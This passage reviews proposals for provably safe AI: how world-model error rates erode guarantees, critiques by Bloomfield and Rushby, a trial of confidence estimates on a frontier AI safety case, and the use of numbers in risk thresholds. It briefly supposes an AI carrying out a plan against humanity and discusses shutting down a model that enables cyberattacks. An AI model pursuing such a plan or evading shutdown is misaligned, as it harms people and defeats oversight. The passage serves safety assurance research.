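The proposal also explains how errors in the world model affect the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system proved safe relative to the model will be safe in reality with probability at least

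(1 − ε)^n

A controller that makes one decision a second takes about 3.2 × 10^8 steps in ten years. Even with ε at 10^-12, the chance that the model is wrong at some point could be as high as 3 in 10,000. If the world model assumed a perfect processor, a chip with a failure rate of 100 FIT would alone give an ε of about 3 × 10^-11, or a 0.9% chance of a fault in ten years. The world model therefore needs to include hardware faults, as in the fault-tolerance proofs described earlier.

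Critics object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. The best defense of the proposal is that an AI able to carry out a complicated plan against humanity must be able to predict the world well, so good models must be possible. But an AI's plan is dangerous even if it works only nine times in ten, and a guarantee needs a world model that is right far more often than that. People may also be unable to inspect the AI's model.

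*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that AI agents should learn models that people can analyse formally, and cites early methods for measuring how far a simplified model differs from the original. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) cautions that accurate predictions are not enough for safety, because errors can also enter through a system's observations, memory or actions.

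Bloomfield and Rushby call guaranteed safe AI speculative and argue that it covers only three of the eight steps that engineers follow for aircraft: describing the environment, setting the safety requirements and verifying the system. The missing steps include hazard analysis and checking that the requirements deal with every hazard, which they consider the most error-prone. This is a fair criticism of the proposal as a complete method, though its supporters could add those steps.

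In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write that existential threats would need "massive assurance", and they criticise regulators for paying much attention to trivial tests. They also considered existential threats remote. That judgement predates the AI advances of 2026, but their argument about assurance doesn't depend on it.

### A trial on a frontier AI safety case

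*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* shows how hard it is to reach even modest confidence. The paper applies Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building assurance cases, to a published argument that an AI model would not make cyberattacks unacceptably more dangerous. It examines the claim that, if the model enabled a new kind of attack, its developer would take it offline within seven days. The developer would have to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within the next five and shut the model down within one more.

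For illustration, they assumed 60%, 90% and 80% confidence in these three steps, and also assigned confidence to four supporting assumptions. Multiplying all seven gave 20% confidence in the claim. Adding up the seven doubts instead left no confidence. With either method, 95% confidence in the claim would require about 99.3% in each of the seven parts. The researchers expected this to be very hard, and the claim was only a small part of the whole safety case.

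A confidence of 95% would also be far too low for a catastrophic risk. If the remaining 5% is the chance that the argument is flawed, and a flaw leads to catastrophe 1% of the time, the risk is 5 in 10,000. For the total doubt to be 10^-6, the doubt in each of the seven parts would have to be about 1.4 × 10^-7.

Both methods treat every part as essential and give no credit for a second argument for the same claim. They also penalise thoroughness, because each additional doubtful claim lowers the total. The researchers leave open whether a better-structured argument could reach the confidence that catastrophic risks require.

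They also tried asking language models instead of human experts to estimate the probabilities. This makes an estimate easier to reproduce, but several copies of one model could make the same mistake.

### Using numbers to rank risks

Many people who work on safety would rely less heavily on such numbers. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. The participants preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about quantitative ones. They most often relied on reviews, checklists and searches for reasons a claim might be false.

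Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies estimate risks and use the estimates to help set capability thresholds, but not make any decision automatically based on them. If an estimate exceeded the limit, for example, the company might have to inform its board or test the system further. They also warn that a strict limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have different outside experts estimate different steps, so that no one can adjust the final result.

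*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that measurable probabilities would make thresholds easier to test and defend. This seems right for risks with enough data to show that an estimate was wrong, but for extinction that evidence would arrive too late.

An engineer may need only a ranking to choose hardware. Suppose doubts about the argument contribute 10^-6 to the risk of catastrophe. Reducing the contribution from random hardware failures from 10^-5 to 10^-7 would make the total risk ten times smaller, but reducing it further to 10^-9 would lower the total by only 9%. The engineer can therefore defend a hardware limit of about 10^-7, because beyond that point money is better spent on checking the specification and the fault model. This reasoning would justify a failure budget for the chips, but not a decision to run the AI.
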